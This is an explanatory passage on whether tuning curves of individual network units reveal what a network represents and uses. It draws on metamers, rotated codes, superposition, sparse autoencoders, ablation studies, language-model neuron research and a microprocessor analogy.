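Tuning comparisons and regression usually rely on stimuli the researcher chooses, and a model and a brain can respond alike to all of those but differently to others. For example, a unit might compute $x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the energies in two sound channels, while a neuron needs energy in both channels and responds with twice the smaller value. If the two channels have equal energy in every test sound, the unit and neuron respond identically. Both give 4 for the sound $(2,2)$, but for $(4,0)$ the unit gives 4 and the neuron gives 0.

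Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, developed a way to find such stimuli. They record the activations that a natural sound or image produces at one model stage, then adjust random noise step by step until it produces almost the same activations there. The model treats the resulting stimulus, called a model metamer, as equal to the original from that stage onwards, however different the two may be otherwise. If people ignore the same differences as the model, they should recognise the metamer as the same word or object.

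The researchers tested ten image networks and two hearing networks. People chose among 16 categories for the images and 793 words for the speech. They could generally recognise metamers from early stages, but recognition dropped markedly at late stages for both kinds of network. For the images it fell to near chance, and many of them looked like noise. The models still classified the metamers correctly, as intended. Networks trained without labels failed in the same way. Changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still did worse than the models.

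The two hearing networks share their architectures and word-recognition task with two of the networks that beat the filter bank in the study by Tuckute and colleagues. Three of the image networks ranked first, second and fourth on a public benchmark for predicting neural responses. A model can therefore predict the brain's responses to natural stimuli better than other models and still be insensitive to differences that matter to people.

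Metamers test what people recognise, not how neurons are tuned, so they cannot show that a particular match between a unit and a neuron is false, but they help to show at which stages a network departs from human perception. Where people still recognise early-stage metamers, the early units have kept the information people need, which fits with those units' resemblance to neurons at early stages of the brain. Feather and colleagues found that the late-stage metamers people failed to recognise were mostly unrecognisable to other networks too. Much of what a late stage discards is therefore peculiar to that network, and neither the task nor the training data required it.

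## Whether a unit's tuning shows what the network represents and uses

A match between a unit's tuning and a neuron's does not show that the network represents a feature, such as onsets at 3 kHz, or that it uses that feature, for example to recognise a "t". People who measure a unit's tuning usually want to draw conclusions of this kind.

### Correlation, decoding and use

Tuning shows that a unit's activation correlates with a feature of the test sounds. A stronger claim is that one can decode the feature from the network, meaning that a classifier trained on the activations identifies the feature in new sounds. A third, separate claim is that the network uses the unit's signal, so that changing the signal would change the output.

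Decoding usually relies on a classifier that combines many units. Suppose half of all sounds contain a 3 kHz onset, and a unit's activation has a correlation of 0.3 with the onset's presence. If activations follow normal distributions of equal spread, the best guess from this unit is right 62% of the time. With a hundred such units whose other variation is independent, the best guess is right 99.9% of the time. To support a decoding claim, researchers have to test the classifier on sounds it was not trained on and compare it with one that works directly from the cochleagram. The cochleagram also contains the onset, so a successful classifier does not by itself show that the network did anything to extract it.

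Being able to decode the onset from a unit doesn't show that the network uses that unit either. If two units always have the same activation and the output depends only on the first, the onset is equally easy to decode from both, but silencing the second doesn't change the output.

A network can also use a feature that none of its units is tuned to. Let $z$ be $1$ when the onset is present and $-1$ when it is absent, and let $m$ be $1$ or $-1$ at random. One unit carries $m$ and another carries $mz$. Neither activation nor any weighted sum of the two correlates with $z$, but their product is $z$, so a later stage that multiplies them recovers the onset perfectly. Lampinen (2025), in *Representation biases*, discusses a more elaborate case, homomorphic encryption, in which a computer calculates with data that stay encrypted throughout. The patterns inside such a system reveal very little about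 what it computes.

Ordinary networks show a milder form of the problem. *Representation Biases* reports that features can dominate a network's activity because they are simple, common in the training data or early in a sequence. Linear features tend to dominate the activity of large language models, although these models also represent many nonlinear features weakly. A researcher surveying tuning would therefore find the dominant features first, even if others matter more to the output.

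### Rotating a two-unit code

Even when a network both encodes and uses a feature, the feature need not belong to a single unit. Let unit $a$ respond to onsets at 1 kHz and unit $b$ to onsets at 3 kHz, and replace them with

$$c=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad d=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}.$$

Unit $c$ responds to onsets in either band. Onsets at 1 kHz excite unit $d$, and onsets at 3 kHz suppress it. Yet any weighted sum that a later unit could form from the old activations is still available from the new ones:

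$$w_a a+w_b b=\frac{w_a+w_b}{\sqrt2}\,c+\frac{w_a-w_b}{\sqrt2}\,d.$$

For example, activations of 4 and 2 with weights of 3 and 1 give a sum of 14. After rotation, the activations are 4.24 and 1.41, the new weights are 2.83 and 1.41, and the sum is still 14. A linear decoder can therefore produce the same output from either code, although every receptive field has changed. The similarity measures discussed earlier that ignore the tuning of single units also fail to distinguish the two codes.

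The effect of silencing a unit also changes. Silencing $a$ removes only the 1 kHz onsets. If $c$ is silenced instead, the network can still detect which band has the stronger onset, but it can't distinguish onsets in both bands from onsets in neither.

The two codes stop being equivalent when each unit applies a nonlinear function to its activation, such as one that sets negative values to zero. With that function, the original activations $(2,4)$ and $(3,3)$ both become $(4.24,0)$ after rotation, so the rotated code no longer distinguishes two sounds that the original code did. Rotating the code of such a network changes what it computes, which gives some reason to expect its individual units to matter.

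### Axes that recur across networks and brains

If the choice of axes were arbitrary, we wouldn't expect separately trained networks to develop units with similar tuning. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) studied several brain systems and networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different architectures and objectives, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. The shared axes also had practical advantages, such as requiring fewer active neurons and less wiring.

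*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* compares units across 12 language models. It pairs each unit of one model with the most strongly correlated unit of another on one set of sentences and scores the pairs on different sentences. It then rotates one model's activations at random and repeats the procedure. Rotation lowered the mean correlation from 0.27 to 0.25, a small drop that occurred in all 12 comparisons. It also lowered the match with brain scans of people reading, by 17% in one experiment and 27% in another.

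In the same study, a rotation chosen to maximise the match did far better than the models' own axes. "Partially canonical" therefore means that the units match better than random directions but much worse than the best ones. The preference for the models' own axes over random ones was close to zero in untrained models and grew during training, so the architecture can explain little of it. In the vision networks and sensory cortices that Khosla and colleagues studied, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation, which is reassuring for research on hearing and vision.

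*Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks must have matching individual axes if they solve a sufficiently hard task with as few resources as possible and a linear map plus a constant relates their activations. This proof does not explain the language-model result in *Partially canonical axes*, which examines the residual stream, the running total to which each model layer adds its output. No nonlinear function is applied separately to each value in that total. The study suggests that these values may get their tuning from units that do have such a function, or that the training algorithm may favour particular axes because it scales each weight's update separately.

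Using recordings from people, *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* finds that different people's brains share many dimensions of activity, but that most of these become visible only after each person's data is rotated separately. Only about the first ten dimensions had a shared location in the brain. This only partly conflicts with Khosla and colleagues' result, because two people can have cells with the same tuning in different places. A comparison by location would miss such cells, but a method that pairs cells by their responses can find them.

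### More features than units

Superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units, would explain why single units often describe a network poorly. Take two units and three features, and give each feature its own pattern of activation:

$$\mathbf{f}_1=(1,0),\quad \mathbf{f}_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\quad \mathbf{f}_3=\left(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

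A later unit can read a feature by taking the inner product of the activations with that feature's pattern. When only feature 1 is present, the result is 1 for feature 1 and $-0.5$ for each of the others, so a threshold at zero identifies it. When features 1 and 2 occur together, both readings fall to 0.5. When all three occur, the patterns cancel and every reading is zero. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. It also works better with more units, because random patterns then overlap less. In a model layer of 1,000 units, the typical overlap between two random patterns of length 1 is about 0.03.

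A single unit's tuning is confusing in this code because feature 1 raises the first unit's activation, while features 2 and 3 both lower it. In larger networks, a unit may respond positively to several unrelated features, which makes it polysemantic and gives it a low FSI. For example, a well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features from the activations. It is a second network that receives the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of the first, computes a large set of non-negative values $\mathbf{u}$ and rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from them by lowering

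$$\lVert\mathbf{x}-D\mathbf{u}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j u_j .$$

The columns of $D$ are the dictionary elements. Olshausen and Field used a similar method on photographs, with image patches instead of activations. In the example above, an ideal dictionary would contain the three patterns, and each of its values would respond to one feature. A researcher can then measure the tuning of dictionary elements instead of units.

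The penalty pushes each of these elements to respond rarely, so a high lifetime sparseness is partly built in. More seriously, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, report that sparse autoencoders can yield plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random. A random layer roughly preserves which inputs resemble each other, so a sparse autoencoder trained on it can pick up regularities in the text or sound itself. An element that responds only to dates may therefore show that dates form a distinct group in the text, and nothing about what the network learned. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating such explanations as statistical estimates, with a stated uncertainty, and testing them against explicit alternatives. An untrained copy of the network is an obvious alternative to include.

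Some researchers now doubt that superposition is the main reason units look confusing. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argued that faults in the architecture caused the confusing units in InceptionV1, an early image network. With an improved architecture and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting each unit's positive and negative activations separately. Much of the rest looks to Cammarata like gradual growth, as in a unit that detected the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

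Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts. A unit judged by its strongest responses nearly always looks more selective, as the FSI calculations with 25 excerpts showed. *Partially canonical axes* includes weak activations in its average over 12 language models, which may be one reason its results for single units are less favourable. It also concerns the residual stream, whereas Cammarata examined units that have their own curves.

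### Removing selective units

The direct way to test whether a network uses a unit is to remove the unit's signal, a method called ablation. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in three image networks: a small one that read handwritten digits, an 11-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer one trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. They held one unit at zero, measured the increase in the network's error on new images, and compared that increase with the unit's class selectivity.

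Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed. In the CIFAR-10 network it was $-0.428$, so more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no correlation. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they replaced class selectivity with mutual information, so the results don't depend on the class selectivity index, which gives low scores to units with some information about many classes.

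The result of ablating a unit depends on the value it is held at. Morcos and colleagues found that holding units at their average activation did more damage than holding them at zero. Their networks set negative values to zero, so zero is probably a common activation for many units, while the average may be rare. An unusual replacement value can cause damage unrelated to the information the unit carries.

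Redundancy can hide a unit's importance. Suppose ten identical units each contribute 1 to a sum, and a later unit responds when the sum exceeds 5. The later unit still responds after any four of the ten are removed, but stops responding if a fifth is removed. Someone who removed only one unit in each test would wrongly conclude that the network used none of them.

Later studies found signs of this. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) report in *Selectivity considered harmful* that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units in 2018, but that when they removed many units together, the results suggested that selectivity was beneficial. Zhou and colleagues found in the same year that removing a class-selective unit could make a network worse at some classes and better at others, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The affected class was not always the one the unit preferred.

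### Training against selectivity

Ablation can only show how a finished network depends on its units. Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether networks need selective units in the first place, so they changed the training objective to

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{\mathrm{SI}},$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{SI}}$ is the average class selectivity of the units. A negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. They trained 20 networks at each setting and left the output layer alone, because its units have to be selective.

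| Network and images | Change in selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | Reduced | Up by more than 2% at best |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Reduced about 20-fold | Down by about 2% |
| All networks tested | Increased | Down significantly |

The network might have kept its selectivity but moved it from single units to weighted sums of units, as in the change from $a$ and $b$ to $c$ and $d$. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for highly selective weighted sums and found that the training had suppressed these too.

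Their experiment shows that networks can classify images well without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. Class selectivity is also a stricter requirement than tuning in general. A unit tuned to an edge or an onset may be indispensable yet have a low class-selectivity score because it responds to many classes. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study by Ukita (2018) in which removing units strongly tuned to orientation did more damage than removing weakly tuned ones.

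### What units contribute in language models

Several studies from November 2026 tested the effects of units in language models. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of activations in each token's chosen experts to zero, the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. Strong activations therefore account for most of the experts' effect on its predictions, which supports describing units by their strong responses.

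A small share of the units can still be a large number, however. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in 23 models and counted the units that each model had to keep. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token. In the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, their rule keeps about 18% of the active units if the count includes an always-on expert that they had left untouched. Explaining one output may therefore take a very large number of units, even if each has a clear job.

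Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a unit adds to the output as well as what activates it. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the answer "John" more likely for questions about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and about the author of a Gospel (John). These subjects seem unrelated when the unit is judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention the name. The tuning measurement may be accurate, but it does not show the unit's role in producing the answer.

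Shone and Dunlap found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They usually had to change many units to make a model get a fact wrong, which is another example of the redundancy problem, but those units generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Researchers can also add a unit's signal where it would normally be absent. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that this steers a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need training. Their result shows that the signal can change the output, but researchers have to remove the signal from an ordinary run to find out whether the output depended on it.

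### Tuning curves and lesions in a microprocessor

In all these tests, nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip whose workings engineers understand completely. The chip's "behaviours" were three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated each transistor's switching as spikes and plotted it against the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. Some transistors had clear tuning curves, even though no transistor's function is to represent brightness and each is only very indirectly related to the picture on the screen.

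They then removed the transistors one at a time. Of roughly 3,500, 1,565 had no effect on any game and 1,560 stopped all three. The rest stopped only one or two, because they carry out elementary operations, such as parts of an addition, that some games needed and others did not. A researcher might have mistaken one of these for a transistor specific to *Donkey Kong*.

One can object that a chip is unlike a brain or a trained network. Engineers designed the chip to run any program, so its wiring contains nothing specific to the games. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's connections to its task, so a unit tuned to a relevant feature is more likely to have that tuning because the feature helps with the task. Chips also have little of the redundancy that lets networks tolerate the loss of a unit. Finally, three games are a small sample of behaviour, and testing a wider range of programs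 would have shown that the supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor was a general-purpose part.

The objection is right that we can't infer from the 6502 how often tuning misleads in the auditory cortex or in a speech network. But the chip still shows that a unit's role can't be safely inferred from its tuning or from the effects of removing it. Some of its transistors are clearly tuned to things they don't represent, and removing some of them disables particular behaviours they aren't specialised for. Trained networks provide milder examples, such as the path-integrating network of Schøyen and colleagues, in which removing the most grid-like units did no more harm than removing random ones. The objection also suggests testing many behaviours before naming a unit after one of them.

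### Testing a claim about one unit

Suppose a researcher claims that the hypothetical unit from the first section detects onsets at 3 kHz and that the network uses it to recognise "t". It makes sense to start with the easiest tests that could refute this claim and leave the most demanding for last.

The researcher first measures the unit's tuning, using the same stimuli and estimator as for the neuron if the claim relies on a match between the two. The description of the tuning should be precise enough to test. In this case, it is excitation at a delay of 10 milliseconds and inhibition at 20.

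The description then has to predict the unit's activation for new sounds. Because the unit has no noise, every error counts against the description. The result depends heavily on which new sounds are chosen. Tigges and colleagues' written descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text. For a unit that responds to mentions of Colorado, the description "American states" might pass that test too. Tigges and colleagues also silenced units and replaced their activations with those the descriptions predicted. Where the units were strongly active, this undid 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair, which is harder to achieve with a vague description.

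The researcher next looks for counterexamples, both sounds that fit the description but leave the unit inactive and sounds that activate it without fitting. The bare tone and the filtered "t" from the first section are the obvious candidates, and an optimiser can find less obvious ones, as it does for model metamers. Text written using Tigges and colleagues' descriptions activated units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Generated stimuli can also distinguish between models of real neurons. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict brain activity equally well until researchers used them to make images intended to control the firing of neurons in monkeys.

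The researcher should intervene on the unit last, because the earlier tests determine what to change. Silencing the unit should make the network worse at recognising "t", and adding its signal to a sound without an onset should make the network more likely to answer "t". The researcher should compare these effects with those of other equally active units, try several replacement values, and silence similar units together in case they are redundant. Testing the network on other speech sounds is just as important. If silencing the unit impairs recognition of every consonant equally, the network uses the unit, but the claim that it serves to recognise "t" is wrong.
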